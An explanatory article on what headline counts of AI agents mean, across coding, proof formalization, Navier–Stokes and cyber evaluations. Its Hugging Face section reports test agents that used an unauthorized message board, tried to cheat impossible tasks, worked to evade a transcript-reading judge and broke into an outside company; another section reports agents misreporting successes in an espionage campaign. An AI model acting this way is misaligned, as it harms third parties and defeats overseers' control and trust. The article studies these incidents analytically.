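Lin began FastRender, Cursor's browser, in November 2025 as a personal project, and about 2,000 agents worked on it at its peak. A few days after it became widely known, a programmer who goes by embedding-shape, infuriated by the hype, built a rival with one agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the rival had 20,000 lines of code and FastRender had about 1.6 million, 80 times as many.

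Willison tried both browsers on his own blog. In a post about Lin's article, he writes that FastRender displayed the blog mostly correctly but repeated a closing quotation mark several times. The one-agent browser put everything in the right place but left out an image. FastRender has 80 times as much code, but it did not give a better result, at least on this page. FastRender also displayed Google's home page, with badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Lin showed Willison pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub that were usable but a little slow. Comparing the browsers on one page is a very small test, and FastRender may well handle more of the web than the one-agent browser.

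Neither browser ran JavaScript, the language that makes most modern web pages interactive. The browser that embedding-shape describes in *Building a Basic HTML/CSS Browser Using Human Intelligence and AI Assistance* doesn't support it. FastRender's agents were writing a JavaScript engine, but one of them switched JavaScript off because the engine wasn't ready. Some of FastRender's extra code may therefore belong to features users couldn't see yet.

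Both browsers are written in Rust. The rival's rules banned outside Rust packages but let it use Windows, macOS and Linux to draw text and images. FastRender's agents chose nearly all of their outside packages themselves. These included Skia for drawing, HarfBuzz for shaping text, and Taffy for two complicated kinds of page layout. One agent also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, so it wouldn't have to wait for other agents to finish writing one. The trade publication R&D World also lists Mozilla's Servo browser engine. FastRender's glitches convinced Willison that it wasn't just a wrapper around an existing engine, but "from scratch" describes the smaller rival better.

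The projects also differed in how much people helped the agents. Once a FastRender run had started, Lin could stop the agents, but nobody could steer them. Before the runs, Cursor had split the browser into streams of work for separate machines and taught the agents to compare screenshots of their pages with correct images. In the rival project, a person whom Willison calls a talented engineer directed the single agent. Planning agents did much of that job in FastRender.

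According to embedding-shape, the single agent ran on GPT-5.2, which Lin also used, so a better model doesn't explain how one agent and one person got so far. But they had the advantage of knowing from FastRender that agents could build a browser.

Willison wrote on the forum Hacker News that FastRender had seemed to be the first real case of thousands of agents achieving something that nothing else could, but that the one-agent browser had undermined that impression. The one-agent browser shows that a basic browser doesn't require thousands of agents. FastRender's agents may still have contributed something, because they worked for a week without a person guiding them. Cursor could test this by giving a single agent the same goal, also without guidance, and seeing how far it gets.

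### More code for the same result

Lin reports that FastRender used trillions of tokens. Even one trillion would be about 600,000 tokens per line of code. The models probably read most of these tokens rather than writing them. On the screen that Lin shared with Willison, one machine appeared to have sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models and received about 0.5 billion back.

A later test suggests that much of the code was unnecessary too. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and compares Cursor's old swarm software with a new version. Both versions had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. They used the same models and had four hours each, without access to the internet or the original code. The new version passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the hidden tests and the old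 version between 11 and 77 per cent, depending on the models.

A reporter who judged the two versions of the swarm by their activity would have picked the worse one. With one pair of models, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. With another model, Grok 4.5, the old version recorded 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the new version's rate. Lin concludes that most of these were busywork. By the time Cursor paused the run, the agents' changes had clashed more than 70,000 times, and planners that had no information about each other had built three separate packages for the same part of the database.

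Lin compared two swarms but gave no score for a single agent, so the test shows the value of good coordination rather than of having many agents. Lin suspects that the benefit of a swarm comes less from parallel work than from how it uses context windows. A planner's context window doesn't fill up with code details, and a worker's doesn't have to hold the whole project. If Lin is right, a few agents with separate roles could have much of the advantage of hundreds.

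### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents formalized a simplified version of his argument rather than discovering a new proof. Formalizing it meant rewriting it in enough detail for the proof checker Lean to verify every step.

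That was still a very large job. Anthropic says people had expected it to take years, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do it. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalization can now do. Someone who reads only that AI agents proved the theorem could easily think the agents had matched Wiles.

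Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean twice. It carried out the first run in August 2026 and published it in September. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of that run. Martin (2026) describes the second run, published in November, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
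| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean code | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination software | Prove2Me, a platform designed for formalizing mathematics | A general-purpose database and version control |
| Mathematics supplied | The theorem in one line, and public projects from which the agents adapted 106 files | 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas already proved |
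| Human direction during the run | Occasional comments on priorities | None |

The November run had at least ten times as many agents as the August run and finished about nine times as fast, but the larger number of agents does not account for the whole speedup. The time a run takes depends on how many tokens the agents write and how quickly they write them. Together they wrote about 19,400 tokens a second in November, three times the August rate of about 6,300. The other factor of three came from needing only a third as many tokens.

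Adding agents can easily make a team write faster, but it rarely reduces the tokens a job takes. In most of the controlled tests, teams used more tokens than single agents, so the token saving probably came from the newer model and the material supplied at the start. The newer model also contributed some of the extra writing speed, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it as up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1. If it was the full 30 per cent faster, the larger number of agents sped up the writing by a factor of only about 2.4.

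This split is rough, because agents with narrower jobs may also waste fewer tokens. But it suggests each agent did far less in November. If "dozens" means about 50, each agent wrote about 126 tokens a second in August, compared with 19 in November. The 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead agent to give them new tasks.

The supplied material saved the November team a lot of work. The team started with 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and didn't have to decide how to define the mathematical objects in them. In August, people wrote only the final theorem in Lean, and the agents had to work out the intermediate statements as well as prove them. Some of those statements were false, and on the last day a false lemma got past one reviewing agent before another found a counterexample.

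Other changes made the second run harder. Nobody set priorities, and the agents had to work without Prove2Me, the Columbia University system that had rescued the first project. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that the earliest attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. Prove2Me gave them a shared map of what remained to be proved. The November team managed with an ordinary database, perhaps because the newer model is better at coordinating, or because the list of 60 statements provided some of the same information as the map.

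Running 1,000 agents was also an engineering achievement. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own small virtual machine.

Readers can also be misled when a company doesn't mention the agents. Anthropic's launch announcement lists the formalization among the things its new models did in testing and gives the time as 30 hours, but that sentence doesn't mention the 1,000 agents or the 47 lemmas. A reader might think one copy of the model did the work in little more than a day. At November's average pace, a single agent would need more than three years to write as many tokens.

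### Why a known proof suits a large team

Several agents can work on a long proof at once, even though each step relies on earlier ones. Lean can check a step as soon as someone has written down exactly what the earlier steps state, whether or not anyone has proved them. One agent can therefore prove the tenth step while another is still working on the third.

In the August timeline, the agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument by the ninth day, although a result those steps depended on was still unproved. They proved the last open statement on the eleventh evening, and within seconds Prove2Me marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

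The agents could work in this order because Wiles and others had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Without a known proof, nobody can give agents a reliable list of intermediate statements, because nobody knows which ones are true or useful. The project is therefore weak evidence about what 1,000 agents could do on an unsolved problem.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes problem was unsolved when OpenAI's agents started on it. OpenAI tried its new model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, but the 10,000 agents in its announcement were one group that worked only on Navier–Stokes.

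The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 300 billion for all the problems. For 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens is an average of 13 million each, or about 41 tokens a second over 88 hours. A single agent writing at that pace would need about 100 years to produce all 130 billion.

These averages have two weaknesses. The 130 billion tokens may include those of smaller groups that worked on other versions of the problem, in which case each of the 10,000 agents produced fewer on average. Many agents also joined only after a team of nearly 100 had settled the question about fluids without viscosity, known as the Euler problem, in about 50 hours. If that team started when the first agents did, 38 hours remained. Agents that produced 13 million tokens each in 38 hours would have written about 95 a second, and one agent at that speed would need 43 years to produce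 all 130 billion.

A single agent might not need all 130 billion tokens, because it wouldn't repeat what others had done. If Ord's estimate of what swarms are worth held for 10,000 agents, one agent could match them in between ten months and six years. This extrapolates a long way from the estimate, and an agent that ran for years would have to rely on summaries of most of its own work. But on any of these figures, using so many agents cut the time from months or decades to less than four days.

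The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. That is about 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes, with about 48,000 tokens of other work between messages. The agents evidently did most of their work alone, though a single message with the right idea could have mattered more than thousands of others.

In a post about OpenAI's announcement, Willison estimates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

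### A hard problem, and a misplaced cause

The agents solved the problem, and Lean has checked the proof. Scientific American notes that it was only the second Millennium Prize problem anyone had solved, and in September Quanta Magazine ranked the proof as by far the most important that an AI model had produced.

The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, until its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations must grow enormous yet cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth, so agents could not have found the construction by blind trial.

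The theorem would be just as important if ten agents had proved it, so a headline with 10,000 agents does not exaggerate its importance. But the headline is misleading if it leads readers to think that the problem was solved because of the number of agents, since at least three other things helped.

The most important factor was probably the model. OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", had been training it only since 28 August, and gives its sudden improvement as one reason for trying the problems. The Euler result is the best evidence that the model mattered more than the number of agents. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, a total of about 5,000 agent-hours, which is under 1 per cent of what 10,000 agents would put in over 88 hours. The model could therefore settle a major open question with fairly few agents, although OpenAI had listed this question among its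 "easier" ones. The result does not show that a single agent could have done the same, and one agent would need about seven months to work that many hours.

People also helped direct the work. After seeing the Euler solution, OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it, and gave them the Euler solution to build on. If the same number of agents had stayed spread across all the problems, they might have solved none of them.

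OpenAI also had reason to think that the time was right, because it started after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's, and had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. If it did happen, part of the agents' success came from the two mathematicians' ideas, and even less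 of it was due to the number of agents.

### A test that could separate the causes

A company would have to change the model, the budget and the teamwork one at a time to find out how much each contributed. Navier–Stokes is no longer suitable, because a model could look up the published proof or learn it in training. A set of smaller unsolved problems would work better, with Lean to check the answers. The company could try each problem in five ways, with the same hints every time and no human help during the runs.

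| Run | Model | Agents | Total output tokens | Can agents communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | New | 100 | 100 million | Yes |
| Older model | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 million | Yes |
| Small budget | New | 100 | 10 million | Yes |
| Separate agents | New | 100 | 100 million | No |
| One agent | New | 1 | 100 million | Not applicable |

If the full team solved 60 per cent of the problems and the older model 20 per cent, the better model would account for the 40 percentage points between them. If separate agents also solved 60 per cent, communication would have added nothing. The small-budget run would show how much the success rate depends on the number of tokens, and the single agent would show whether dividing the tokens among 100 agents helps. At 41 tokens a second, the team would need about seven hours for each problem and the single agent about four weeks, so the company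 should record the time as well as the successes.

The effects may not add up, since a better model may also gain more from teamwork. How the team is organised matters too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals. A team without a leader could therefore fail this test even if a well-organised one would pass.

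One problem would not be enough, because a single success or failure could be luck. With 30 problems, the five runs would use about 12 billion output tokens in total. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, those tokens would cost roughly $615,000, less than a tenth of the cost estimated the same way for the Navier–Stokes run.

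## What does the number of agents mean in cyber evaluations and attacks?

In computer security, the number of agents is a fair guide to how many targets an attacker can try at once, but a poor one to how strong a defence the agents can get through. Evaluators measure that ability by putting a model in a simulated company network and recording how far it gets, how many tokens it uses and how many of its attempts succeed.

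### Breadth and depth

An attack has breadth if it covers many targets, and depth if it needs a long chain of dependent steps against one defended network. Breadth was easy to achieve long before AI agents existed. In 2013, computer scientists at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a scanner that let a single machine check almost the whole internet in under 45 minutes. If a firm sets 1,000 agents to look for one well-known flaw on 1,000 customers' websites, each agent's job is simple, and an ordinary scanner might do the same work for much less money.

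Attacks with many sequential steps are harder because the chances of getting through each step multiply. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and failing any of them ends the attempt. An agent that gets through each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack 3.4 per cent of the time (0.9^32). Twenty such agents working separately have about an even chance of at least one success. An agent that gets through each step half the time has about one chance in four billion of completing the attack, and 10,000 of them have about one chance in 430,000 of at least one success. A better model can therefore complete long attacks that no realistic number of copies of a worse model could.

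This changes if agents can share their progress. If each new agent starts where the last one failed, a chain of 32 steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, takes only about 64 tries. But a single agent that can keep retrying each step also needs about 64 tries, so the group is more capable than one agent only if a failure ends an agent's run or locks it out.

### How evaluators measure depth

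The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of them, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps each run completes, so it can compare models even when none finishes.

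Steps are an uneven measure because one may be much harder than the next. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

AISI estimates a time horizon for shorter, self-contained tasks, much as METR does for software. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the ranges are a better test of the newest models.

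| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

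The ten runs are separate attempts, so the sample size is only ten. The difference between three successes and six could be luck, but the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Counting steps gives a finer comparison. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

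Zero Energy is the hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route that its designers planted, so the models had to find their own. Their success is good evidence that models became capable of much deeper attacks within a few months, and a reader could not have learned this from a count of agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with them.

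The two earlier ranges are also easier than a well-run company network in other ways. The models start with some access to the network, no one is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### One long run or many short ones

The results also depend heavily on how many tokens each run may use. On the short tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

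Giving the same model a larger token budget lets it work for longer, which can greatly lengthen its measured time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models of mid-2026 from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is a rough extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite in May took a person 12 hours.

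AISI also found that no model it had tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose a firm had 100 million tokens to use on that range with one of those models. A single agent could use all of them, but ten separate agents would have 10 million each and would all run out before finishing. The firm could announce ten times as many agents, but it would be less likely to complete the range. Newer models may need fewer tokens, so the firm could run more agents with the same total.

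A controlled comparison on other kinds of work gives a less extreme result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a fixed number of tokens and compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On two tests that require many steps with tools, the rate rose much less, from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent on software issues and from 65.7 to 72.0 per cent on command-line tasks.

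The benefit of splitting was also smaller for newer models. On a set of difficult maths problems, three of the most recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the set had only 12 problems. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but an attack on a network is more like the tests that require many steps than like an exam. A few long runs would therefore probably use tokens better than many short ones in deep attacks.

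Repeated attempts still help once each run has enough tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and at that rate three attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. But alarms have no consequences in this simulation. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block the other two. More agents could even lower the chance of success if they made the attack easier to notice.

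Irregular, a company that tests AI security and worked with AISI on token budgets, proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If a model at that price succeeded in three runs out of ten, each success would cost about $283. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so a firm could buy 71 for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well behind the leading models. If all 71 agents got stuck at the same early step, the firm would have used more agents but got less far into the attack than with one Opus run.

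### Teams against single agents and people

Researchers began comparing teams with single agents when models were far weaker than they are now. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities (2024)* tested a single GPT-4 agent on 15 security flaws that were already public. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given a description of each flaw, but only 7 per cent, or one flaw, without the descriptions.

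In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used a team of agents to address the problem of finding the flaw. A planning agent explored the system and decided which subagents to start. They tested the team on 14 real flaws that the agents did not know about in advance, and it did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs.

The abstract does not say that the team and the single agent had equal token budgets, so this gain is not evidence that a team beats a single agent given the same number of tokens. Repeated attempts alone could produce a gain that large. If an agent succeeds 7 per cent of the time, five separate attempts have a 30 per cent chance of at least one success, which is 4.3 times as high and matches the team's figure by coincidence. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so the gain from five attempts would be smaller in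 practice. Giving a single agent a description of the flaw made a larger difference than using a team, since it raised the agent's success rate about twelvefold, though on a different set of flaws.

A later study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing (2025)*, compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses, with permission, in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One of the AI systems, ARTEMIS, starts subagents as it needs them and checks their findings before reporting them. It found nine genuine weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 82 per cent of its 11 reports were correct.

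Running subagents in parallel probably helped ARTEMIS cover more ground. A person who notices three promising machines has to examine them one at a time, while ARTEMIS can give each to a different subagent. The study lists this as an advantage of AI agents, along with systematic searching and low cost. The rules also favoured speed, because participants had at most ten hours of active work, while most professional tests last one or two weeks. With two weeks, the human participants could have returned to the leads they had put aside.

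The study does not show how much of the result was due to parallel work. The researchers left comparisons of different designs and settings to future work, so they did not test a version of ARTEMIS that used the same model and budget but followed one lead at a time. The sample was also too small for meaningful statistical tests. The network's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the result is better evidence that ARTEMIS can find many weaknesses across a large network than that it can get through an active defence.

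### Thousands of requests and a handful of breaches

In its November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At the peak of the attack, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

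The rate of requests measures how busy the agents were. At two requests per second, they would make 7,200 in an hour, whether or not any of those requests helped the attackers break in. The number of breaches measures success. Even if the attackers broke into five of the organisations, they failed at the other 25. Doubling the number of agents could have doubled the requests without adding a breach, if the remaining targets had defences that the model could not get through.

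Anthropic's correction shows that the request rate is a poor measure of an attack's outcome. The company first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate was hundreds of times lower, but the number of breached organisations stayed the same.

The agents' own reports of success were also unreliable. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check such claims, which limited how much they could gain from working faster. A firm that counted every reported success would include some failures, as it would if it counted solutions to a puzzle without checking them.

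### Who counted as an attacker of Hugging Face

Agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The figures of about 1,200 and 700 agents for this attack come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the period up to 13 July.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test. To find the agents that had used a message board without permission, it searched their transcripts for the board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, one for each agent's run. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes the internal model as a prototype it did not intend to release.

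METR then had GPT-5.6 Sol read these transcripts, along with about 100 from earlier searches, for evidence that agents had taken part in the attack. The resulting figure of roughly 700 includes both agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems and agents that only did work clearly meant to help, such as looking for login details. Some may have taken part only briefly. METR warns that its AI analysts were often unreliable and probably made uncaught errors, so the 700 is an estimate rather than an exact count.

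The number of messages also depends on what one counts. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. METR reassembled the fragments and counted just over 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 per agent. A reporter who used the raw number of entries would have given a figure about 17 times as high.

### How the attack spread

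The figure of 700 counts the agents that joined the attack. It doesn't measure the attack's breadth, as a count of scanned websites would, because the agents had one main outside target. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of the agents in the test used the board, and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack.

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. The share rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a first way into Hugging Face's systems. Participation was much lower among agents overall, since most agents in the test never found the board and about 500 of the 1,200 that used it at some point did not join the attack. Both the overall rate and the rate among long-time users of the board matter to a company that wants to supervise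 its agents.

The agents that used the board had usually received tasks that flaws in the test made impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The 90 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary agents would join an attack if another agent asked them to.

METR found strong evidence of cooperation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. When they were close to the end of their budgets, some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments whose only benefit would be information for the others. A single agent could not have run some of these experiments, because the information became available only after its run had ended. A group can therefore sometimes go deeper than one agent, however many tokens that agent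 has.

But those experiments belonged to the agents' wider effort to cheat on the test. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents made the most important advances. One found working login details on 10 July and a first way in early the next morning. Another gained much deeper access that afternoon. Hundreds of agents joined after the first way in was known, so getting inside did not take 700 agents. Those few agents did have help, since the search for login details began with another agent's request on the board.

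### How difficult was the attack?

METR says it is hard to know, without further experiments, how difficult the agents' achievements were. It also could not tell how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much distracted them. The agents complained of duplicated work, broke each other's shared files and sometimes ignored instructions to wait.

They also spent days trying to get past an automated judge that OpenAI was not using. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they did not submit them because they believed the judge would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and many had read the same paper about the test, so adding more copies mostly added agents with the same mistaken belief.

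Hugging Face's network, unlike a cyber range, has no fixed number of steps and no estimate of how long they would take an expert. The attack was more than a scan, since the agents got inside a working company's systems and moved through them. But the count of 700 agents doesn't show how strong the network's defenses were. Rerunning the attack on a copy of the network, with one agent and then with larger groups on the same total budget, would show how much the number of agents mattered. Outside researchers cannot run that test with the model responsible for most of the attack. METR was unable to query it during the investigation, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

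## How can a claim about many agents be checked?

A reader can check a claim about many agents by finding out what the agents did, what fewer agents would have achieved, and how hard the work was. Sometimes, though, the number of agents is itself the news, and the reader only needs to know exactly what it includes.

### When the number itself matters

An agent count can help readers judge how fast a group of agents works, what the work costs and how many targets the group can reach at once. The number of agents also affects how the group behaves and whether people can supervise it.

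The number of agents running at the same time is the useful figure for judging speed and hardware. Lin's large machines at Cursor each ran about 300 agents, so 10,000 concurrent agents would need about 33 such machines. One machine could run the same 10,000 agents in batches, but it would take much longer. After an attack, the total number of agents that took part matters more, because any of them may have copied a password or left itself a way back in, so defenders need to trace them all.

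### Can people supervise a swarm?

Tom Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book about AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms should be illegal. He thinks a person needs to keep track of what agents do, and that this is possible for perhaps fewer than ten agents. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face, but he also lists attacks by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a site for sharing code, and on Australian government websites.

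Davenport is right that nobody can follow everything a large swarm does. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, or roughly 330 tokens, more than 3,000 people would need a year of full-time reading to get through the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem. A person couldn't keep up with even one of those agents, since each wrote about 41 tokens a second on average, more than seven times as fast as a person reads.

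People who supervise agents have to read samples, limit what the agents can reach, and check the results. How many agents one person can supervise depends on the work. When Anthropic's 1,000 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean checked every step, so nobody had to read millions of lines to know that the proof was correct. But Lean's checks would not have revealed an agent trying to break out of its virtual machine, so someone had to watch for that separately.

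The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for a ban on swarms because OpenAI had set the agents to work separately, and they became a group only after they found a way to exchange messages. To prevent this, a law would have had to cover thousands of separate runs of the kind companies routinely use to test their models. Davenport writes that OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and 1,200 is the number that used the message board.

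A legal limit on the number of agents would also need to define whether it counts agents running at once or total sessions. Carlini's compiler project used 16 agents at a time but nearly 2,000 sessions in total, and a firm limited to nine agents at a time could run them for longer.

Davenport cites a Google DeepMind article that applies political economist Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning work on shared resources to agents. According to the article, "ease of monitoring is the single most critical factor" in whether people can govern such resources together. The DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor each other, but admit that nobody knows yet how to make this work. Davenport wants people to do the monitoring. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack suggests that neither agents nor people are enough alone, since METR used a model to read the transcripts but found it often unreliable.

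A large number of agents is a good reason to ask how a company supervises them, but a weaker reason for a ban, because the danger depends at least as much on what the agents can access and whether they can communicate.

### How group size changes behaviour

Some experiments study the number of agents itself. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes one that Giordano De Marzo, a computational social scientist at the University of Konstanz, and colleagues published in *Science Advances*. They built groups of agents from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

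Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small majorities could grow until the whole group agreed. De Marzo found that every model followed the same mathematical law, with one number that differed between models. The researchers call this number the majority force, and it measures how strongly the majority attracts an agent. The law also describes how atoms in a magnet line up. In the textbook version of the magnet model, the chance of choosing option A is

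(1 + tanh(β × m)) / 2

where β is the majority force, m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a group holds A, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses A about 69 per cent of the time, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the figure is 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink.

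Groups became very unlikely to agree above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. A group of 20 Llama agents would therefore probably agree, and a group of 200 probably would not. A safety test on one agent could not reveal this difference, because the agents in both groups are the same model with the same instructions.

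De Marzo warns that individually well-behaved agents could settle into harmful behaviour as a group "purely through conformity". The experiment makes this plausible but does not show it, because neither option was right or wrong, and agents with evidence might resist a mistaken majority. The models tested are also obsolete. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so today's models may agree in groups of well over 1,000.

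Öz puts the number of agents in the headline, which is reasonable because the researchers varied group size. De Marzo says the results do not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks", though readers might take the story that way. The results are a reason to be careful with reports that many agents agreed on an answer. If the agents saw each other's choices, 1,000 votes may contain little more information than the first few.

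### Are groups the real frontier?

In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, an opinion article in TIME, Giansiracusa (2026) argues that the frontier of AI is what a colony of models can accomplish together, rather than what each model can do alone. This is partly right about the most impressive results. A group of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody has shown that one agent could have done so in a practical amount of time.

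The claim is much weaker as an explanation of why AI is improving. In matched-budget comparisons, teams sometimes did far better than single agents and sometimes far worse, and replacing the model often made a larger difference. For example, no run with GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's hardest cyber range, while every run with GPT-6 Astra that finished did. De Marzo's results also suggest that what a group of agents can do depends on the model, since more capable models could hold larger groups together.

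The best evidence for Giansiracusa's view is that better coordination software more than doubled the scores of some teams at about the same cost. If gains of that size became common while new models improved more slowly, better coordination between agents could become the main source of progress.

### Ten questions to ask

The questions below start with what the number covers, because the other answers are hard to interpret without it. If an answer is missing, readers should conclude less from the story, but shouldn't assume the company is hiding a weak result.

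1. What does the number count? It could be a peak, a running total, a sample size or a number of job titles. Only a peak describes how many agents worked at the same time. If the report doesn't specify, the number is at best a rough upper limit on that peak.

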